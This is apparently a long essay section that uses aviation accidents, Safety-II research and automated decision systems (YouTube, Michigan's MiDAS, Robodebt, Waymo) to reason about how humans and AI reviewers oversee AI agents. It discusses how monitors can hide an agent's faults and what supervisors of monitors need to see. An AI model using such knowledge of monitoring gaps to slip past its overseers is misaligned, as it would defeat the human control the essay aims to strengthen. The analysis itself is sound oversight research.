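Aviation has figures that the hospitals and software companies lack. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, including David Woods, used audits in which observers ride along on ordinary flights. It found that aircraft malfunctions were a "threat" on 20% of normal flights. The group defined a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margin, so the term covers minor faults as well as serious ones.

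Jon Holbrook, a psychologist at NASA, based a thought experiment on this finding. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) states the finding more strongly, saying that pilots intervene to manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. Holbrook combines this with 80%, the upper end of the common estimate that human error plays a part in 70% to 80% of accidents. He also uses worldwide figures for jets from 2007 to 2016, when there were 244 million departures and 388 accidents.

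| | Flights ending in an accident | Flights without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Put down to what people did | 310 (80% of 388) | 48,799,922 (20% of the rest) |
| Not put down to what people did | 78 | 195,199,690 |

For every accident blamed on human error, then, crews dealt with a malfunction on about 157,000 flights that landed without an accident. Holbrook rightly concludes that anyone who studies only errors ignores most of how people affect a system. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, uses the 20% figure to argue that technology cannot replace pilots, but that does not follow from the figure.

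Only some of those 48.8 million flights would have ended in an accident if the crew had done nothing about the malfunction. If that share is *p*, crews prevented 48.8 million × *p* accidents. If *p* is one in 10,000, they prevented about 4,900 accidents in ten years, far more than the 310 attributed to their errors. If it is one in a million, they prevented about 49. The number prevented equals the number attributed to crew error when *p* is about one in 157,000. That is a small share, and the true value is probably higher, but the audits do not provide it.

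Knowing *p* would not be enough to decide whether to automate, because a machine that replaced the pilots would also handle some of the malfunctions. If *p* is one in 1,000, then 48,800 flights depended on the crew. Automation that handled 99% of those would lose 488 flights, more than human error does now, while automation that handled 99.9% would lose 49. The decision therefore depends on how well the machine handles the dangerous malfunctions, including those its designers never considered.

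Major incidents are better evidence on that point. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found malfunctions in more than half of the major incidents it reviewed, and the crews contained them. Designers had not anticipated some of these failures, and in those cases the pilots often had no checklist and relied on what they knew about flying. These failures were surprises in the technical sense, and the pilots absorbed them. Airlines told the group that failures without a checklist may be becoming more common, as aircraft systems grow more tightly connected and harder to test in every combination.

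### Safety-II and its critics

Holbrook's table is an argument for what Erik Hollnagel calls Safety-II, which means studying everyday work to support what goes right. Hollnagel uses Safety-I for the study of accidents and incidents to prevent what goes wrong. Safety-II has a practical advantage in a very safe industry because ordinary flights provide data every day, while accidents are rare. Holbrook estimates that if one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, it can take up to six years to tell from the accident record whether a new safety measure worked.

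Those data have been limited. Holbrook found that the standard cockpit audits focus on how crews respond and do not systematically record how they anticipate, monitor or learn, so his team interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers about all four abilities. Pilots described listening to other crews on the shared radio channel, and noticing from an unusual weight on the controls that fuel might be unevenly distributed. In a survey, 92% of tower controllers said they showed resilience at work at least once a day, and 75% said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions their procedures did not specify. The second figure is more useful because it concerns something more definite, whereas people tend to rate themselves generously on a quality like resilience.

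Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature. She argued that safety engineers have spent decades finding hazards in advance and designing them out, not simply waiting for accidents and counting failures, and that a theory that credits operators with keeping systems safe undervalues that work. The aviation evidence partly supports her. An airliner has thousands of components that can fail, and the working group notes that redundancy or a written procedure handles most kinds of failure. Engineers had probably made many of the 48.8 million malfunctions in Holbrook's table easy to manage.

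The usual reply is that Safety-II is meant to complement engineering, and Holbrook agrees that a safe industry needs both approaches. That is fair, but it leaves open how much each contributes, and so how much safety a company would lose by removing the operators. Leveson's point is stronger for hazards that engineers have foreseen and tested against than for failures without a checklist, although Leveson would answer that better analysis could have found many of those too.

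The sociologist Diane Vaughan raised a different problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. But the shuttle kept coming back safely, and each time the engineers widened what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Those involved were mostly following accepted procedures and believed that they were managing the risk. They worked in the same programme as the mission controllers whom Woods presents as a model of adaptive capacity.

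In a model by the resilience researchers Cook and Rasmussen, pressure to save money and effort pushes an organisation towards a boundary beyond which accidents happen. Nobody knows exactly where the boundary is, so the organisation keeps a margin. When people cross into the margin and nothing bad happens, the margin shrinks, which Cook and Rasmussen call "marginal creep". They recommend finding out how close the work is to the boundary and making sure that everyone involved agrees. Forbidding adaptation would not achieve this, since staff who hide beds from their managers are already adapting out of sight.

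Skilled adaptation is often hard to tell from deviance that has come to seem normal. When an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or not properly set up, airline rules generally tell the crew to abandon the landing and go around. In the audits that the working group used, crews did so in only 3% of these unstabilised approaches. They landed within all limits in 87%, and in the other 10% they landed but exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly long. On this evidence the crews were very good at rescuing a poor approach. But they also learned from each safe landing that they could ignore the rule, and the group lists the lack of visible bad consequences as one reason pilots depart from procedures. Going around was not a simple remedy, because crews exceeded some limit in 98% of go-arounds.

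Watching people at work can therefore establish that they adapt, how they do it and what they use, but not what would have happened on the same flight or shift without the adaptation. Comparisons help a little. Holbrook's team took recorded data from 1,000 flights, half of which had gone too fast at 1,000 feet, and searched the other half for flights that had shown the same warning signs and recovered. They found a pilot who had traded height for speed in a way that kept braking options open. To learn whether that action caused the recovery, someone would have to fly the approach again in a simulator without it.

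### Does a person reviewing AI actions work under these conditions?

None of the people in these studies was checking an AI, so the findings apply to AI oversight only by analogy. The analogy is stronger for reviewers who have what helped the nurses, engineers and pilots: direct contact with the process, knowledge of its context, colleagues to call on, and enough authority to depart from procedure.

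**Direct contact** is a matter of degree. STELLA points out that engineers never touch the software itself and know it only through screens and their own mental models. They could still probe it by typing a command and seeing what came back. A developer working with a coding agent can do the same. An employee who reads an excerpt flagged by an AI reviewer usually has only the excerpt, unless the company also provides the full record and a way to query the system. According to SNAFUcatchers, experts may also need to stay in regular contact with a system to be of immediate use when it fails.

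The nurse on the short-staffed ward found the missing orders because the nurse could predict them from the patient's chest pain. Developers have similar **knowledge of context** about their own projects. They know what they asked for, and may also know that the "old" database is still in use. Someone at an AI company who judges strangers' sessions must infer this from the text, much as the AI reviewer does, and so adds less new information.

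A company's monitoring team, however, has better access to **colleagues**. It can bring in the engineers who trained the model, whereas a developer at a permission prompt often works alone. The software companies' experience suggests that this help arrives quickly but takes time to use, which matters under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

**Authority** differs even more. Developers can refuse a command or stop the agent without justifying it, and can even switch off the checks. Employees who review a queue of flagged cases against written criteria may only be able to confirm or dismiss each one. They also need somewhere to report anything odd that fits no criterion.

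A developer asked to approve an agent's actions therefore has most of what the nurse had, yet still approves nearly everything. One likely reason is that the nurses and pilots, like Bainbridge's manual operators, caught problems while doing the work. If so, developers may contribute less by approving actions than by noticing problems when they run the program or read the changed code, and a company could automate the approvals without losing that contribution. But the junior doctors also noticed things in passing, until a new system made looking too slow. To find out whether the same would happen to developers, an observer could use Patterson's method, sitting with them for about sixty hours before and after the approval prompts are removed and recording whether they still look at what the agent is doing.

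## What accident investigations show about automation that watches automation

Airliners carry recorders, so after a crash investigators can usually establish what each automatic system did second by second and what the pilots said about it. Few industries have such good records of machines supervising other machines. An autopilot flies the aircraft while separate systems detect stalls, high ground and other traffic, and some of these systems can take control. The pilots supervise all of them, much as staff at an AI company supervise both the agents and the AI reviewers.

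These records are mostly evidence about monitoring and responding. They are also relevant to learning, because in several of the accidents below someone had encountered the danger earlier, but that knowledge did not help prevent the accident.

### Eighteen events retraced from the machine's side

In 2025 Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) sets out their findings. Rayo's team focused on the automation, whereas accident reports often focus on the crew's mistakes. For each event, the team traced how the automation's activity, the crew's understanding of it and the real situation stopped matching, and how, if at all, anyone corrected the mismatch.

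The wider accident record has examples of most of these findings. One finding is that automated systems can hide each other's faults, and that a system compensating for another's fault can put the aircraft in a state that is harder to recover from. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was descending towards Amsterdam when one of its two height sensors wrongly indicated that it was already at the runway. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it would for touchdown. The autopilot took its height from the other sensor and kept the aircraft on the correct path by raising the nose. The descent looked normal for a while, though the aircraft was losing speed. The crew reacted too late to prevent a stall, and nine people died.

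*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of accidents for MITRE, describes an older case. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive before the crew recovered. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automation could hide a failure by compensating for it. An AI reviewer could similarly hide an agent's confusion. If it kept blocking the agent's bad commands and the agent kept finding acceptable substitutes, the developer would see steady progress. Claude Code's cap on blocked commands limits how long that can last.

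Automation can also work against the crew. In 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing. They pushed the nose down to continue the approach, while the autopilot, still in that mode, adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Three years earlier, near Moscow, another crew had fought the autopilot of a closely related Airbus in much the same way and regained control only after several extreme swings of the nose.

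Systems meant to protect against failures can themselves miss a fault, which delays the crew's diagnosis, or raise a false alert that prompts the wrong response. Gawron describes the crash of a Fokker 100 at São Paulo in 1996. A thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, deployed during take-off, but the pilots received an erroneous alert that an automatic system had disconnected. In another crash that year, off the Dominican Republic, a probably blocked speed sensor led to a warning that the aircraft was flying too fast and, shortly afterwards, a warning that it was about to stall, so more alerts would not have helped the crew.

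Rayo and colleagues also found that connections between automated systems can spread a fault from one to another, and that the overall complexity can hide links that make supposedly independent backups fail together. Control may then return to the pilots late and abruptly. Pilots tell each other aloud when they hand over control, but an autopilot can simply disconnect, as one did near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, when icing conditions disturbed the controls of a commuter aircraft. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right and hit the ground before the crew could correct the roll.

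In the eighteen events, the crews were central to resolving such problems, mainly by reconfiguring the automation, which means switching off one system, changing another's mode or choosing a different source of data while the rest keeps running. Besides being able to fly by hand, a skill that can fade with disuse, a pilot has to know which parts depend on which and be willing to turn some of them off. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who are fully confident only when every automatic function is working, and are therefore reluctant to use less automation even when something goes wrong. According to Claims Journal (2013), the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that pilots have more trouble with malfunctions of automated systems because they may not understand the systems or may lack training on them.

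Nearly every finding in the study is that automation "can" do something harmful. Eighteen abnormal events are enough to establish that, but not to estimate how often it happens. The study's title mentions how automation helped as well as how it hindered, but all six of the main findings Woods lists are about problems. The study is best read as a catalogue of ways layered automation fails, which a company could use as a checklist for its own layers.

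### Lion Air flight 610

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show several of these mechanisms at once. Boeing added the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) to push the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, for up to ten seconds, paused for five and started again if the reading was still high. Boeing's manuals and training did not describe MCAS to pilots.

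On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. The accident then went as follows:

1. The sensor gave an angle about 21 degrees too high.
2. At take-off the captain's control column began to shake, which is the standard warning of a stall. The speed and height readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The aircraft was not in fact stalling.
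3. The crew retracted the flaps. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so it now became active and moved the nose down.
4. The captain used a thumb switch to bring the nose back up. MCAS stopped, waited and started again. At one point the crew extended the flaps, which stopped it, but they had no reason to connect the two events. When they retracted the flaps, it resumed.
5. The captain corrected the nose more than twenty times while the crew worked through a checklist for unreliable speed readings and spoke to air traffic control.
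6. The captain handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabiliser moved further each time, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. They did not know about MCAS either, but they recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself. They used two switches to cut its electric power and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser with a hand wheel. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident records get, although the evening crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Reconfiguring the automation worked without anyone having to understand why it was misbehaving.

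The evening crew had responded well to the surprise, but the captain's log entry mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, so the airline's mechanics and the next crew did not learn of them in time.

Reconfiguring did not always work, either. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew about the first crash and used the same switches. By then their aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the hand wheel. They switched the electric power back on to get the nose up, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed. Boeing's emergency procedure relied on a manual control that the automation had already made unusable. An AI company should likewise ask whether its stop buttons still work after an agent has been running unsupervised for an hour, and what state they leave the system in.

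Safety engineers can fairly object that MCAS needed a second sensor more than it needed resourceful pilots. Aircraft designers expect sensors to fail and have long handled this by comparing several readings, and Boeing's later version of MCAS does compare both sensors. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and the company dismissed the concern. An alert that should have shown the two sensors disagreeing did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Someone at Boeing had therefore anticipated the fault. It surprised only the pilots, whose understanding of the aircraft did not include MCAS.

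MCAS itself worked as designed. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that automation which "performs as designed" can still cause accidents if the crew cannot tell what state the automation is in. The same could happen with an AI reviewer such as Claude Code's, which does not receive command results and so cannot check its assessment of the situation against them.

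### What the supervisor of a monitor needs to see

One theme Woods lists from the eighteen-event study is that people who monitor automation that monitors other automation need to be able to observe new things. Someone who supervises one machine needs to know what it is doing and what it will do next. If a second machine monitors the first, that person also needs to know whether the monitor is working, which data it relies on and what it has already corrected.

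Airlines and manufacturers have reached a similar view. *SE208*, a research plan from an aviation safety programme, cites a study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents, 15 of which involved crews who did not know the state of their aircraft's systems. (The two sets of 18 may overlap.) The plan calls for displays that show what the automated systems are doing now, what they should do next and which data they are using, and for alerts that escalate if the crew has not dealt with them correctly.

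In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer fourteen rules for designing such displays. They argue that pop-up messages suit simple, predictable situations, while uncertain, complex ones call for graphs that are always visible. A good display makes departures from the usual pattern stand out even if nobody yet knows what they mean. Context also helps people see when an alarm is wrong. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate can set off a hospital alarm all day, but a nurse who can see the patient's normal rate will realise the threshold is wrong for that patient.

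By these rules, a queue of flagged cases is a poor way to watch for surprises, because it works like a pop-up and contains only what the AI reviewer recognised as suspicious. A continuous chart of what agents normally do, such as which machines they contact and how often they retry a blocked action, might reveal a change that no single flag describes. The evidence for the rules is still thin. Jalaeian and colleagues built them from 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners had used them to assess existing designs. That tests whether designers can apply the rules, but not whether operators catch more faults with the resulting displays.

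### When the automatic warning was right

On the night of 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a flight crew followed a person's instruction instead of a correct automatic one. A Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height. Both carried collision-avoidance equipment, which exchanges signals with the other aircraft and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

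A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen and degraded the telephones. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later their equipment issued a command to climb. The crew discussed the contradiction, the controller repeated his instruction, and they continued down. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, was also descending, following its own equipment. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

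The equipment did not send its instructions to the ground, so the controller could not see them. The Russian crew had conflicting guidance about whether to obey the equipment or the controller, because the international rules and their own manuals were unclear. Calling the accident "human error" therefore leaves out how the equipment, people and rules interacted. The automatic instruction was still better than the controller's, for reasons that would apply in other encounters. It was based on direct measurements between the two aircraft, and it coordinated both manoeuvres within seconds.

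Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the automatic command. That decision caused the danger, but the pilots avoided a collision by looking out of the window and manoeuvring by eye. International rules did not clearly require crews to put the automatic command first until after Überlingen.

The US Air Force went further with its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which it began installing in F-16s in 2014. The system continually projects the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. When there is barely time left to avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the fighter went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio for the trainee to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out.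 The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

Human adaptive capacity could not have helped an unconscious pilot flying alone. But the designers also limited the system to a hazard they could define precisely, and they gave higher priority to not interfering with the pilot than to avoiding the ground. It acts later than a competent pilot would, and the pilot can override it. MCAS also took control to prevent a well-defined danger, but it relied on one sensor, activated repeatedly and was unknown to the pilots it overrode.

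Most warning systems lie between these cases and leave the response to people. At Boston in 1989, a Boeing 767 on approach was descending too fast after the captain had changed the autopilot's mode. A ground-proximity alarm and a call from the tower prompted the crew to abandon the landing at about 500 feet. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, pilots pulled up after a similar alarm but did not retract the speed brakes, the wing panels that slow an aircraft, and they hit a mountain. The correct warning was of limited use because the crew still had to complete every step of the escape within seconds.

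Designers sometimes silence a warning deliberately. Collision-avoidance equipment stops issuing climb and descend commands below roughly 1,000 feet, where a needless manoeuvre could be dangerous. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people (Skores, *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*, CNN). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found that the aviation regulator and the Army had failed to share and analyse data that could have revealed the risk of a collision. The NTSB also wants the regulator to study whether newer equipment could safely give warnings at lower heights. The investigators' remedy includes more automation as well as better learning by the people in charge of it.

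### Petrov and the false missile warning

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a command bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

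Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he had doubts about a system so recently put into service. He later said he had been only about 50% sure. His superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

Petrov had two advantages over the Russian crew at Überlingen. He knew how nuclear wars were expected to start and what the radar showed, and neither piece of information came from the satellites. The Russian crew followed a controller over their equipment, even though the controller's information was worse. Petrov also had minutes to decide and could reasonably wait for confirmation, whereas the crew had no safe way to wait.

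The Lion Air crews fit the same pattern. They had a second set of instruments that MCAS did not use, which gave them reason to distrust it, and the crew that cut its power in time survived. Human override therefore tends to help when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks, enough time to use it, and a way to intervene that still works. It tends to do harm when the machine has better information and someone must act at once.

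For AI agents, this rule gives more weight to an override by the project's developer than to one by an employee who sees only an excerpt, and pausing the agent usually provides the time needed. But the rule is harder to apply during an event than to state afterwards. The Russian crew thought the controller was better informed than they were, and the controller did have a view of the whole sky that they lacked.

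### The events nobody investigates

Accident files cannot settle whether overriding automation does more good than harm, because they leave out half of the relevant cases:

| | The person follows the machine | The person overrides the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | No accident, so usually no file | Überlingen, 2002 |
| **The machine is wrong** | Amsterdam, 2009 | No accident, so usually no file (Petrov is an exception) |

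Petrov's story became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most successful overrides are less dramatic and go unrecorded, like most of the malfunctions that crews handle on ordinary flights. People also don't report the many times they obeyed a correct warning. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* criticizes such gaps in the record of how pilots contribute to safety, but the criticism applies equally to the record of how machines do.

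Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with incidents that ended well. Geuther and Ancel's *An Analysis of the Role of Safety Nets* examines reports of such incidents in a confidential NASA database to see what the last lines of defence contributed. Reporting is voluntary, so the database contains only what people noticed and chose to report. Gawron cites an official review of accident and incident reports, some of them from this database. The review found incorrect settings in 28% of the reports but confusion about the automation's mode in only 6%. The reviewers suspected that the 6% figure was too low, because people can hardly report confusion they were not aware of.

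Near misses are also easy to use for advocacy. In February 2023, a FedEx crew descending through fog at Austin, Texas, broke off its landing because a Southwest jet was on the same runway. In Aero Crew News' *NTSB report on 2023 near miss in Austin*, the president of the pilots' union cites the case as proof that aircraft need two pilots. The crew did prevent a disaster. But a controller had cleared both aircraft to use the runway, and the airport had no radar for detecting traffic on the ground, so a company that sells such radar could cite the same case to argue that airports need it.

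Overall accident figures avoid the problem of choosing cases, and they show that flying has become safer. Learmount, in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 41 fatal airline accidents with 2,230 deaths in 1985, and 11 with 420 deaths in 2025, when airlines carried many more passengers. However, 1985 was the deadliest year on record, and engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The figures still make it hard to argue that cockpit automation has made flying more dangerous on balance. Even Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, grant that it had brought safety benefits.

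*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) is one attempt to isolate automation's share of the harm, using US accident records from 1983 to 1999. It found that mechanical problems contributed significantly to the accident total, while automation problems did not. The published statistics imply only about sixteen data points, roughly one per year, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. The records also end well before Boeing introduced MCAS.

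The Air Force can count the pilots its system saved because it records what the aircraft was doing when the system took over. AI companies could do even better, because an agent's commands leave a log and engineers can rerun many of them in a sandbox to see what would have happened. A company could keep every case where a person and an AI reviewer disagreed, add a random sample of cases where they agreed, and later check who was right, which would fill all four cells of the table.

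## Organisations that replaced human judgement with software

Some organisations have moved a whole class of decisions from people to software and published figures on the results. YouTube did this with video removals, Michigan with unemployment fraud, the Australian government with welfare debts, and the robotaxi company Waymo with driving. None ran a controlled experiment, and they often changed a rule or threshold at the same time, so the raw figures reflect several causes.

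### YouTube without its reviewers

Before March 2020, YouTube's software picked out videos that might break its rules and sent them to human reviewers. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, and the company used their decisions to train the software. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube let the software remove videos that nobody had checked. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

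YouTube removed about 11 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, roughly twice as many as in the first, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the figures for appeals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
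| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Creators appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, so appeals rose only because removals did. But the appeals succeeded twice as often, and the share of removed videos that were reinstated rose from under 1% to about 1.5%. The true error rate was probably higher, because some creators never appeal. They also had less reason to appeal, since YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review.

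These figures don't show whether YouTube chose badly, because it lowered its threshold for removing videos at the same time as it lost its reviewers, and nobody published a count of the harmful videos that stayed online in either quarter. YouTube also expected errors and assigned extra resources to appeals, so people made some of the judgements after removal instead of before it. As reviewers became available again, the company sent them where they would matter most. YouGov, citing a Financial Times interview, reports that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said computers didn't understand cultural context as well as people do.

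### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that identified suspected fraud and imposed penalties. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the public policy programme University of Michigan STPP (2024). Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could be good in itself, because computers are cheaper and more consistent. But he thought the system was catching far too many innocent people.

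The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is 93%, which comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review gave a lower figure. It appeared in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which also separated the cases that a person had handled:

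| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then a human investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that had gone through an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the cases, since the agency did not assign them at random. It is also uncertain which cases involved staff, because three months earlier the agency had said that staff were involved in about 28,000. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had not intended to commit fraud but had received money they were not entitled to, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing.

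Even so, investigators let through thousands of bad findings, most of which seem to have come from a single rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have been working and hiding it during all seven weeks on benefits.

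The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. By the time of that interim report, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the staff-involved cases it had re-examined. Reasons other than averaging accounted for reversals in only about 13% of the cases. Involving staff did little good when the agency's own method treated an average as proof.

Lawyers for the unemployed noticed the problem when appeals surged and their clients kept winning, according to material published by the Maryland General Assembly. But appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. Each successful appeal could have taught the agency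 something about its rule, but most people with grounds to appeal never won one.

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and returned them to trained staff. A later state law required a person to verify every fraud finding, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Repairing the damage took much longer than switching the system off. The agency finished its review two years later, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. People who had sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

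### Robodebt

Australia's government made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more precise pay details. The department could claim a debt only after this review.

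The scheme that became known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went online nationally in September 2016. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the change. The department now asked recipients to explain a discrepancy online. If they did not, or if they only confirmed the employer's annual figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and raised a debt wherever the average was too high. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

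Robodebt's first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them. The department aimed to start as many cases in a week as it usually had in a year, according to Information Age. Slow human review had therefore limited how many people a mistake could affect. It had also made the department choose its strongest cases, which had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money.

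The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. But it also described a manual version in 2015, in which staff claimed debts based on the tax office's figures whenever a recipient did not reply. The earlier process had protected people because officers investigated. Once the policy required officers to accept the averaged figures, their involvement no longer offered the same protection.

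Lawyers at the Department of Social Services anticipated the problem in late 2014, when they warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would not change. Better anticipation alone would not have prevented the problem, because the government failed to act on the warning it already had.

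The department also made errors hard to contest. It left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and told officers to direct callers to the website. It sent letters to addresses that were years out of date. In the pilots only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, so officials could have expected most of the others to receive debts based on averages. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, yet it asked about income from up to five years earlier.

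Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019. The department did hire people during that time, but they were inexperienced and on short-term contracts. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, according to Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024).

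Many recommendations in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) concern an organisation's ability to learn. The commission wanted managers to consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their objections. It wanted the department to alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raised significant legal questions. It also suggested a public body that could audit automated decisions. People had already found the fault repeatedly, so these measures would help only if someone with the authority to stop the scheme had to respond to such findings.

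### Waymo's average and its worst evening

Waymo's record is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that removing people must make a system less safe. Its software does all the driving that a taxi driver would do. A remote team answers questions from cars that encounter something unclear, as Insurance Journal (2025) describes. By June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas:

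| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

That means about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require and publish. The weakest figure may be the human injury rate, which is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than human drivers'.

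However, the comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out incidents such as a car stopping in front of an ambulance.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from the remote team that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked during smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company had not prepared for so many cars to request confirmation at once.

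Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that traffic lights began to fail around noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars to the remote team rose far above their usual level. The team reached its capacity, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

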